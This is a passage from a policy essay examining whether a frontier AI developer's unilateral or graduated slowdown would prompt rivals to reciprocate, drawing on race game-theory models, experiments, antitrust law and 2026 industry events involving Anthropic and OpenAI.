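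American officials could not tell whether China was catching up defensively or exploiting the slowdown, since both would produce the same data centres and models. They would probably assume exploitation and speed up again. A slowdown meant to build trust could then leave each government more suspicious of the other.

I find the second argument more convincing for a long American pause, and the first more convincing for small steps.

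An American delay of a few weeks would give China little to exploit, but it would also do little to calm fears of American dominance. A delay long enough to remove those fears would use up much of the American lead. A Chinese response would also be hard to recognise. If China has not started a race, its best response might be to continue holding back, which American intelligence could easily mistake for no response.

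Testing rules are a more visible place to begin. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. His proposal overlaps with Bessent's speech, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), in which Bessent said he expected an exchange on testing. The United States could require 30 days of safety tests before any frontier release and invite China to adopt a rule of its own. Beijing could read the law and see whether American companies obeyed it, though the rule would delay releases more than training. China already requires security assessments before companies offer many AI services to the public, so Beijing might regard the American rule as a late response to its own.

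## Does restraint spread when there are many rivals?

Most formal models of AI races have only two players, and restraint tends to be harder in those with more. The two-player models are still a good place to start because they isolate the factors that decide whether a rival also slows down: how far apart the two are in the race, how large a catastrophe could be, and who would suffer from it.

### The size of the lead and of the danger

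In the model built by Abraham and colleagues, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme, and exactly one of them reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. That country gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared cost *c*. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

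(½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a country that holds back alone still wins one time in four. The left side is then 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2. If the shared cost is below 2, both countries accelerate. If it is above 2, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

Much depends on the assumption that one accelerating country is enough to cause the full harm. Under that assumption, a country that holds back alone gives up some of its chance of winning without becoming any safer.

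In Roussel and colleagues' model, one state can start ahead, and each state either pauses or races. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both, a loose estimate from surveys of AI researchers. The cost of the catastrophe is expressed as a multiple of the value of winning safely, so a cost of 4 means four times that value. The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race, for two evenly matched states and for a leader that would win nine times in ten if both raced or both paused.

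| Cost of a catastrophe | Level rivals | Clear leader and laggard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| 4 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

A lead can therefore help or hurt mutual restraint. At a cost of 4, the clear leader has so little to gain from haste that it pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too, so neither has to trust the other. At a cost of 2, the leader still pauses, but the laggard keeps going because that is its only chance of winning. A leader that slows first is relying on the laggard to fear the catastrophe enough to pause as well, which the leader's own fear doesn't guarantee.

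If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, the cost at which evenly matched rivals could sustain a joint pause would fall from about 1.6 to 0.8.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe, and also accounts for hostility between them. In this model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard close behind the leader cuts corners on safety to try to gain an advantage. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard draws level, so a leader that slowed and let it catch up might make both safer.

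### What rivals know, and who gets hurt

Becoming evenly matched could also make the race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that choose how much to invest in safety. Each unit of safety reduces a state's performance in the race by one unit, and a disaster hurts both states equally. The states cut safety drastically if they discover that their capabilities are close, and compete less if they discover a wide gap. Public knowledge of each side's capabilities makes the race safer overall, except when a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

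This complicates the case for publishing measures of pace such as OpenAI's perplexity scores. Publishing them could calm a race with wide gaps but speed up a close one. Secrecy is also risky, because a state may race against a rival that is making little progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Albert Einstein said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

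In all these models a catastrophe hurts the loser as well as the winner. If only the winner is at risk, a party that is behind risks less by rushing. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a race where only the winner was at risk, with 338 people playing in pairs. Safe work moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe work by 1.5, and unsafe work also paid more in every round. The race ended at a random point after at least five rounds, and the player in front won a prize. But a winner who had played unsafe throughout had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. The loser kept their smaller earnings however they had played.

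Players often chose unsafe work even at the 90% level, and did so about as often as at 60%, although the researchers had predicted a difference. The rival's behaviour predicted a player's choices, but the player's general attitude to risk did not. In the most detailed analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the rival had made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though that result was less robust.

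If these patterns hold, restraint can spread from one player to another, but least easily to a player that is losing. The researchers looked for the patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so the patterns need to be tested in a new experiment. They are also hard to reconcile with the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which a state that learns it is far behind eases off. A possible explanation is that people hate losing more than the states in the model do.

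### Paying a laggard to hold back

A leader can offer a laggard a better incentive for restraint than its own example. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager analyse a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The name refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and inspects them for signs of weapons work.

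A leader can get a laggard to stop racing by sharing discoveries, even when a promise of money would fail. If the laggard stopped in return for future payments, it might fall so far behind that the leader could safely stop paying. Shared discoveries keep the laggard strong enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word. Neither side has to monitor the other perfectly for this bargain to work.

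When the prize is large, however, offering the laggard a share of the benefits in return for restraint works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. This is probably because a laggard far behind is too small a threat to be worth a deal, and one close behind would rather keep its chance of winning. An American offer to share medical AI with China, for example, would have to come while China was close enough to be a threat but far enough behind to accept.

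The bargain is also hard to extend to many rivals. If a leader pays one laggard to stay out, a second may then have a better chance of winning and ask for a larger payment.

### Promises that carry a penalty

The computer scientist The Anh Han and his colleagues use evolutionary models, in which developers copy whatever has worked for others instead of calculating the best move. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models 100 developers who race in pairs, each working either safely or unsafely throughout. Unsafe work is cheaper and, in the main example, 1.5 times as fast, but a disaster may wipe out the unsafe developer's winnings.

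With that speed advantage, if the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%, unsafe work spreads even though developers as a group would do better with safety. Above 78%, safe work spreads unaided. Below 33%, unsafe work is better for developers as a group, but that calculation leaves out harm to everyone else.

Han and colleagues then let developers promise to work safely. A promise takes effect only if both sides make it, and a penalty slows any developer that breaks it. Developers that never promised go unpunished. In the lower part of the dilemma range, the most successful strategy is to promise safety, keep the promise with others who have made it, race against those who haven't, and punish those who break it. This resembles conditional cooperation with a penalty added.

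The penalty has to slow the cheat much more than the enforcer. Suppose a safe developer moves at speed 1 and a cheat at 1.5. If a safe developer punishes the cheat, and this slows the cheat by 1 and the enforcer by 0.3, the enforcer moves at 0.7 and the cheat at 0.5. If punishment slows both by 1, the enforcer stops while the cheat keeps moving, and some developers then find it worthwhile to make promises and break them.

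Frontier developers have no way to impose such a penalty today. An initiator that resumes racing returns to its normal speed but does not slow the cheat. A chip maker or cloud provider could slow a cheat by delaying the cheat's orders, but it would lose sales and would probably need a government to require the delay.

### From two rivals to five

Han and colleagues studied promises between pairs and left larger groups to future work. They report that without promises, the range in which safety spreads unaided disappears as more racers join. Extending their two-player calculation, on the assumption that the fastest developers split the prize, gives the chance of disaster above which safe work spreads by itself: 78% with two racers, 88% with three, 92% with four and 94% with five. The threshold rises because a safe developer wins only if everyone else is safe too, which is less likely in a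 larger group. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise find that investment in safety falls as the number of states rises, at least when no state knows how capable it is.

More rivals also leave each developer with less money for safety. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, use a version of Han's game in which developers divide a market worth 4 in each round and safe work costs each of them 1. Two safe developers earn 4/2 − 1 = 1 each, four break even, and five lose 0.2 each. The prize at the end may still justify the wait, but a company short of cash might not survive to collect it.

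Pham and colleagues had AI language models play the game in groups of up to five. Unsafe play didn't rise steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between models. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the AI players could often recite the rules but still lost track of the race, and their choices changed with the game's wording.

How much a partial slowdown helps depends on how the risks from different developers combine. Abraham and colleagues assume that one racing country is enough to cause the full harm, so four developers that slow while a fifth races achieve nothing. If instead each of five racing developers has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 23%, and it falls to 5% if four of them stop racing. The second assumption seems closer to the danger of accidents, and the first to the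 danger that a single winner dominates everyone else.

### When one answer affects the next

Suppose an initiator slows and each of its four rivals reciprocates with probability 0.8. If they decide independently, all four do so with probability

0.8<sup>4</sup> = 41%.

But rivals watch one another. Suppose they answer in turn, and the first still joins with probability 0.8. If every rival so far has joined, the next joins with probability 0.95, because it is less afraid of slowing alone. Once one refuses, the probability drops to 0.3 for each of the rest.

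| Outcome | Independent answers | Each answer affects the next |
|---|---|---|
| All four join | 41% | 69% |
| Two or three join | 56% | 14% |
| One or none joins | 3% | 18% |

When rivals influence one another, complete success and near-total failure both become more likely. The order in which an initiator approaches them then matters too. The initiator should start with the rival most likely to accept, if the others care what that rival does.

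Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that changing one participant's threshold can stop such a sequence. If four rivals will slow once one, two, three and four developers respectively have done so, the initiator's step brings in the first rival, which brings in the second, and so on until all five developers have slowed. If the first rival instead requires two developers to have slowed, nobody follows the initiator, although the other three rivals are as willing as before. An observer would see four refusals and might wrongly conclude that all four rivals were exploiters.

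One developer's decision to slow can also make the next rival less willing to slow. Each developer that slows makes it easier for one that doesn't to take the lead, so an exploiter is most tempted when all its rivals have slowed. Restraint spreads only if most rivals are conditional cooperators who fear being the only one to slow.

### Who has to join?

A slowdown needs to include only the AI developers that could catch up while it lasts. Suppose a leader has rivals one, two, three, five and nine months behind. A six-week delay lets only the nearest one catch up, so the leader keeps its place if that rival joins. That rival is less safe, because the next developer is only a month behind it and would overtake it before the six weeks were up. It might therefore agree only to a shorter delay, or insist that the next developer join too. For a four-month delay, the leader needs at least three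 rivals to join. Graduated steps suit this, because more developers can join as the delays get longer.

Open-weight models limit what a slowdown confined to a few companies can achieve. Their developers publish the trained weights, so anyone with enough chips can run and modify them, and nobody can recall them. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. A year earlier, using different methods, it had estimated a gap closer to a year. Both estimates predate the faster progress of 2026 and compare only released models, so they exclude any lead that companies with closed models hold in unreleased ones.

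If outsiders are *L* months behind and keep their present pace while the leaders cut theirs by a fraction *d*, the outsiders catch up after *L*/*d* months.

| How much the leaders slow | Outsiders 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| 25% | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
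| Full pause | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |

If open-weight developers are three months behind a small group of leaders, the leaders could delay their work by two weeks a year for more than six years before the open-weight developers caught up. With a full pause, that would happen in three months.

The table is probably too pessimistic about long slowdowns. Followers learn from the leaders' published research and train on their models' answers, so they would slow down too. If the leaders halved their pace and the followers slowed to 80% of theirs, the followers would take ten months to close a three-month gap instead of six. But a pause might also free up chips and researchers for the followers to use. Either way, catching up with the frontier is easier than passing it, and a follower that catches up may not be able to go much faster than the companies it was copying.

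### When AI moves faster than the replies

Graduated reciprocation also has to work before AGI arrives. In the repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' game, AGI can arrive at random in any round, which ends the race. Until then, each country earns something from ordinary progress. For example, with the earlier payoffs and a shared cost of 1, each country might earn 1 per round if both hold back, 0.8 if both accelerate, and 1.2 if it accelerates alone. If a country that breaks a joint slowdown faces an accelerating rival in every later round, the slowdown is stable only if AGI has less than a 50% chance of arriving in any one round.

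The length of a round is therefore critical. Suppose an initiator takes a month to carry out a step, its rival takes two months to confirm it, and the reply takes another two months on average, so the round lasts five months. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each month, it has a 41% chance of arriving within the round, and the slowdown can hold.

A round with four rivals takes longer than a round with one, because the initiator has to wait for the slowest reply. If the rivals' reply times vary at random around the same two-month average, the last reply takes about 4.2 months. The round then lasts 7.2 months, the chance of AGI arriving within it rises to 53%, and the slowdown fails. This applies a two-country model beyond its intended use, but it shows how having many rivals makes the speed problem worse.

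Faster checking would help. If evaluators already inside the companies cut confirmation from two months to a week, the round would shrink to about 5.4 months and the chance would fall to 43%. The initiator could also take its next step after two or three replies instead of waiting for all four.

A developer can respond fastest to a rival's delay if it has promised its response in advance. It could publish a standing offer to match any confirmed delay of up to four weeks, so that a competitor would know the response before deciding to delay. However, such offers also raise concerns under competition law.

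### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to limit output without asking whether they did any good, and an agreement between companies to release fewer models, or to release them later, could fall under that rule. A safety motive is a weak defence. In 1978 an association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court ruled against the engineers because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

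Rivals that independently copy one company's delay have made no agreement, but courts can infer one from similar behaviour together with other evidence. A series of public invitations and matching replies might count as that evidence. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper inserts, whose executives had used a public call with investors to describe the terms on which it would end a price war with its only major competitor. A standing offer to match delays has a similar form but a different purpose.

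OpenAI's Sam Altman and Chris Lehane are probably right that the company can start without new legislation or an antitrust exemption. None of the steps the companies have taken so far requires rivals to agree on how much to sell. Companies may also lobby together for a law that would slow them all.

The claim becomes doubtful once graduated steps turn into a joint limit. An agreement between two small companies in a crowded market does little harm to customers, but a lasting slowdown would have to cover every frontier developer, and an agreement that broad looks most like a cartel. Companies could ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge a particular plan, but its answer wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or other countries. A law ordering the delay would protect companies better than permission to arrange it themselves, at least in the United States. European and Chinese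 regulators would still have to decide how to treat the delay in their own markets.

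## Does slowing alone cost more influence than it earns?

A developer that slows alone may lose customers and investment as well as time, because customers move to the best models and investors pay for chips expecting those customers to stay. Ambitious researchers may leave for a company that is still pushing ahead. Safety researchers need to study the most advanced models, because some dangerous behaviour may not appear in weaker ones. Officials who write AI rules also tend to listen most to the leading companies. Each loss makes the others worse, since a company with fewer customers can afford fewer chips and then trains a weaker model. If the company that slowed was unusually careful, a less careful rival takes its place, and the dangerous model arrives at about the same time.

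In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark made a version of this argument in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They wrote that one laboratory could pause immediately, but this would achieve much less than a coordinated pause, because "it would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation they wanted. If a slowdown only let the least cautious developers catch up, everyone could be less safe. For a meaningful pause, several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check each other. With such checks in place, Anthropic expected to slow down if the other frontier developers did. It had dropped its earlier pause promise in February, and had since committed to delay only while it had a significant lead.

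The June argument presents a lone pause and a coordinated one as alternatives, but the case for graduated reciprocation is that a lone step can lead to a coordinated one. If every developer took Anthropic's position, each would slow only if others did, so none would go first.

Anthropic's dispute with the American military shows how quickly rivals can replace an AI supplier. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) recounts that Claude was the first frontier model approved for the government's classified networks. Early in 2026 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February the president told federal agencies to stop using its technology. On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight other companies, including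 OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on its classified networks. Anthropic had restricted how customers used its models rather than slowed their development, but a government could replace a slower supplier in the same way.

### When does a lone step pay?

Suppose an unanswered step would lose the initiator *L*, and mutual slowing would gain it *G*, both compared with carrying on as before. If *p* is the chance that the step causes the rival to reciprocate, the step pays on average when

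*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which means *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

If *G*, the gain from reciprocation, is 18, a step that risks a loss of 2 needs more than a 10% chance of causing reciprocation to be worthwhile (2/20), and a step that risks a loss of 12 needs more than a 40% chance (12/30). People who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about slowing alone if they expect different losses or different responses.

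A smaller step lowers *L*, but it may also be easier for a rival to ignore. In this invented example, only the middle step gains more influence than it loses.

| Step | *L* | Chance needed | Chance of causing reciprocation | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week delay | 2 | 10% | 8% | −0.4 |
| Six-week delay | 6 | 25% | 30% | +1.2 |
| Twelve-week delay | 12 | 40% | 35% | −1.5 |

A small step may also gain less when it succeeds. If a rival answers a two-week delay with one of its own and neither side goes further, mutual slowing might be worth 3 instead of 18, and the chance of success needed to justify the step rises from 10% to 40% (2/5). Osgood's small steps are therefore worthwhile only if they lead to larger ones.

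Only reciprocation that the delay causes counts in its favor. Suppose a rival has a 50% chance of slowing after the initiator delays for twelve weeks, but would have had a 30% chance anyway because of its own security failures or a coming law. The delay then raises the chance that the rival slows by only 20 percentage points, half the increase it needs.

### How bad is it if the rival wins?

The size of *L* depends on who would win instead and what they would do. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing for himself, imagines two countries racing to build superintelligent AI. Humanity has a 50% chance of extinction if your own country gets there first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the competitor will rush whatever your country does, rushing is the better choice in this example, because winning is safer and better for your country. Carlsmith accepts this, so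 his example supports the objection when nothing would make the competitor slow down. But winning raises the chance of survival only from 40% to 50%, while mutual slowing raises it to 90%.

The example can also give a break-even chance. The calculation assumes that two racing countries are equally likely to win, and that a country that slows alone is sure to lose. Survival in a world led by your own country scores 100, and extinction scores 0. If both countries slow, the surviving world is halfway between one led by your country and one led by its rival.

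| Value of a surviving world led by the rival | Both race | Your country slows alone | Both slow | Chance of reciprocation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 40 | 90 | 10% |
| 50 | 35 | 20 | 67.5 | 32% |
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 45 | 56% |

The objection is therefore strong for someone who thinks a rival's victory would be about as bad as extinction, and weak for someone who mainly fears extinction. Two American companies under the same laws probably belong near the top of the table, while an American official who fears permanent Chinese dominance belongs near the bottom. All three rows describe dropping out entirely, but a short delay would risk much less.

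Carlsmith's 10% depends on both countries using the extra time to make AI safer. The objection also assumes something, that the careful developer stays careful while it races. If it has to cut safety work to keep its lead, the gap between 50% and 60% could disappear, along with most of the reason to want that developer in front.

Grace offers an example in which restraint is best even though the rival never slows. An AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of destroying humanity and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival is slightly worse than you at using a safe AI and misses the best outcome 5% of the time. If you race, you have an even chance of winning, whereas if you put everything into safety, you are certain to lose but the rival gets half the benefit of your safety work.

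A simplified version of her calculation counts only the best outcome. If both sides race, the chance of that outcome is 86% if you win and about 82% if the rival does, or 84% on average. If you work on safety instead, the rival wins but the risk is halved, so giving up the race raises the chance to 0.93 × 0.95 = 88%.

The result depends on the rival using your safety work. If it used none, the chance would be 82%, and racing would have been better. Restraint is the better choice only if the rival gets at least about 16% of the benefit. This seems achievable for methods that also improve products, since competitors have a commercial reason to copy them. A method that makes a model safer but slower or less useful is less likely to spread. The example also leaves out the possibility that a developer that has fallen behind will no longer have models advanced enough to discover what the leader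 needs to know. It could study a rival's commercial models, but it would need the rival's permission to study unreleased ones.

A more extreme reply is that winning an unsafe race is worth nothing because the winner dies with everyone else. That is true if catastrophe is certain, but at a 50% risk, a developer that prefers its own victory still has a reason to race. This reply alone will therefore rarely persuade a rival.

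### Can restraint earn authority?

A developer that slows may lose commercial influence but gain political influence. The forum essay *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* proposes that Anthropic stop improving its models for three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders verify this, and ask other developers to join. It argues that this would put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders have said they would stop if others did. It also argues that developers that are behind could not catch up much in three months.

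The essay's main evidence is Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos Preview from general release. Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's federal information security office, responded by calling for a German AI safety institute. According to Fudan University, by June Anthropic had widened access from about 40 organisations to about 150, including NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Withholding the model gave Anthropic, a frontier developer, new relationships with bodies that matter in security policy, but a company with a weaker model would have had nothing to withhold.

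Other people could also confirm the danger. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks, and the software's maintainers could check them. One commenter on the essay thought politicians would have dismissed Anthropic's decision as hype if large financial institutions had not also been warning the Treasury. A company that paused because it feared losing control of its next model would have less to show. Unless it published evidence that frightened its rivals' researchers, the public would wonder why it had stopped, and many would suspect a commercial motive.

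Anthropic's call for a coordinated slowdown in June had a much cooler reception. The Trump administration did not support it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, suggested that Anthropic was seeking government intervention to protect its own position. Altman had already described the company's approach to policy as "fear-based marketing". But Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after publishing the call. The episode is evidence that a warning without restraint earns little authority, but it does not show how much a real pause would have earned.

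The essay also argues that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon helped its business more than it hurt. Anthropic had said in court that the government's restrictions would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Yet The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* reports that the company's annualised revenue grew fivefold in five months, to nearly $50 billion by June. Demand for its coding tool is a likelier cause of that growth than admiration for its principles. A commenter doubted that a pause would be as harmless, and the two cases do differ. A company that refuses one customer's terms can still sell better models to everyone else, which it couldn't do if it stopped improving them.

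Some commenters wanted Anthropic to save its influence for later. One called a unilateral pause a one-time, irreversible move with a very low chance of starting a global pause. Another thought it would work better once more researchers at more companies were worried. Opinion did shift that way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI researchers signed the petition for pacing, and Altman said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

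Waiting to slow down also has a drawback, because a week's delay loses more progress as research speeds up. If *L* for a given delay rose from 6 to 12 in a year while *G* stayed at 18, the chance of reciprocation needed would rise from 25% to 40%. Waiting would help only if rivals' willingness to reciprocate grew faster than the loss from the delay. The worry about a one-time move also applies much less to a two-week delay, which a company can repeat. A company that stopped for three months, made little progress on safety and then restarted would find it harder to raise the alarm again.

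Carlsmith adds that pessimism can be self-fulfilling. If each side says the other will obviously race, both probably will. When a leading company argues publicly that pausing alone achieves little, it gives its rivals reason to doubt that it will pause, and perhaps an excuse not to offer a pause themselves.

### What has restraint cost so far?

The most specific commercial figures come from September 2026, soon after Amodei called for a slower pace. *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Standard, compares Anthropic's Claude Fable with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. Astra accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by Ramp, an expenses platform, and Claude Fable for about 8%. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's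 for the first time in over two and a half years. Some investors began to reassess Anthropic's position, while others thought its lead among business customers was too large for Astra to threaten.

Slowing can't have caused these losses, because Anthropic had not yet slowed. Amodei published his essay nine days after Astra's release, and within days the company was considering a new model to compete with Astra. Anthropic's annualised revenue was also still well ahead, at over $65 billion by the end of July, compared with over $40 billion for OpenAI that month.

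Customers also didn't simply follow the rankings. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and Astra second. Anthropic was therefore losing ground with some buyers while it led at least one respected index. This weakens the objection slightly, since it suggests that briefly falling to second place need not decide who gets the customers. It also means that first place doesn't protect a company's sales.

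Several other things were driving customers away. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that businesses worried about rising bills were turning to cheap open-weight models from China for some tasks, and that some users disliked the guardrails on Fable 5. Mint's *A backlash against Anthropic is brewing in Silicon Valley* describes software companies that began using cheaper models after Anthropic launched products that competed with theirs. In June Anthropic had quietly reduced Fable 5's performance for customers building their own AI, then agreed after protests to tell them when they were getting a weaker model. Guardrails and reduced performance are kinds of restraint, so caution may have lost Anthropic some sales. But they made the product worse for particular users, which delaying the next model does not do.

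Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* is the clearest report of a reaction to the September pledges. Some startups were alarmed, though the effect on the two companies' plans to sell shares was unclear. A startup that builds its product on a developer's models has good reason to worry if the next model may come late. It would be more useful to know how many of them moved their business elsewhere than how they first reacted.

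The evidence on how slowing affects a lab's staff is mostly anecdotal. Amodei says that recruits have chosen Anthropic for its responsible practices, which suggests that restraint may attract researchers, but he has an obvious interest in saying so. A better test would be whether pre-training specialists leave Anthropic during its present delay.

Anthropic chose not to release its first Claude in 2022, and Amodei thinks this probably lost the company the lead in consumer AI. Four years later, Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI, largely from businesses. The delay didn't end Anthropic's influence, although it was then a small company in a young market and had less to lose.

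A developer's position in the capability rankings is easier to measure. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports an analysis of the Epoch Capabilities Index in which GPT-4 led for about a year and OpenAI's o1 for just over three months. No other model has led for as long as either. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

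Compared with that, Anthropic's six-week delay is long. Suppose its next model would have led for seven weeks without the delay, and rivals keep to their own schedules. If the release slips by the full six weeks, the model leads for one week. If other research makes up two of those six weeks, it leads for three.

The same figures make the loss look temporary. A developer that misses most of one turn at the top can expect another soon if it keeps improving as fast as its rivals, but only while the lead keeps changing hands. If having the leading model speeds up work on the next one enough, one missed turn could lead to a second, and past turnover would be a poor guide to the future. Anthropic's delay was only days old in early December, so the rankings could not yet show whether its loss would be temporary or lead to another.

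On this evidence, a delay of a few weeks probably loses a frontier developer some sales and some time in the lead, without ending its influence. The evidence supports less confidence about a pause of several months, which no frontier developer has tried since the market became large.

### Should the leader or a follower go first?

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of slowing alone. A developer that is ahead can burn its lead, which means spending time on safety for as long as nobody can overtake it. A developer can also drop out of the race and accept falling behind.

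That time depends on which rivals count. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. A six-week delay by every American developer would use up about a fifth of the average gap. If Anthropic alone delayed, the same six weeks could use up its whole lead, since other American companies are perhaps only weeks behind or already ahead. The American companies can therefore delay together more easily than any of them can alone, so the response of the nearest rival matters most.

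A leader's delay has other advantages as a first step. Rivals are less likely to mistake it for failure, and it lowers the standard they have to match. But the leader has the most revenue at stake, and in some of the race models described earlier, the leader pauses while the laggard carries on.

Supporters of "pausing from behind" recommend the opposite order. They argue that a laggard that is going to lose anyway should stop and make sure the leader knows, so that the leader can spend more time on safety. The laggard still loses, but it is more likely to survive. This works only if the leader notices the pause, believes it, and uses the time for safety rather than to extend its lead. The laggard must also prefer a safe victory by the leader to a catastrophe.

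An example shows how much this asks. Suppose the laggard has a 10% chance of winning. It values its own safe victory at 100 and the leader's at 60. Whoever wins has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe worth 0 to everyone, which falls to 10% if the leader takes more time. To the laggard, racing is worth

0.8 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60) = 51.2.

Pausing is worth 54 to the laggard if the leader also slows (0.9 × 60) and 48 if it doesn't (0.8 × 60). Compared with not pausing, that is a gain of 2.8 or a loss of 3.2, so the laggard should pause only if the chance of causing the leader to slow is above 53%. If the laggard's chance of winning were 5%, that threshold would drop to 27%.

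The further behind a laggard is, the less it loses by pausing, but the less reason the leader has to care whether it does. A close rival's pause would relieve far more of the pressure on the leader, but the rival would also give up much more.

The leader is therefore the better initiator of a small first delay, provided that the delay is much shorter than its lead. But it may not know how long its lead is. Its competitors may have stronger unreleased models, so the company at the top of the public rankings may already be behind.
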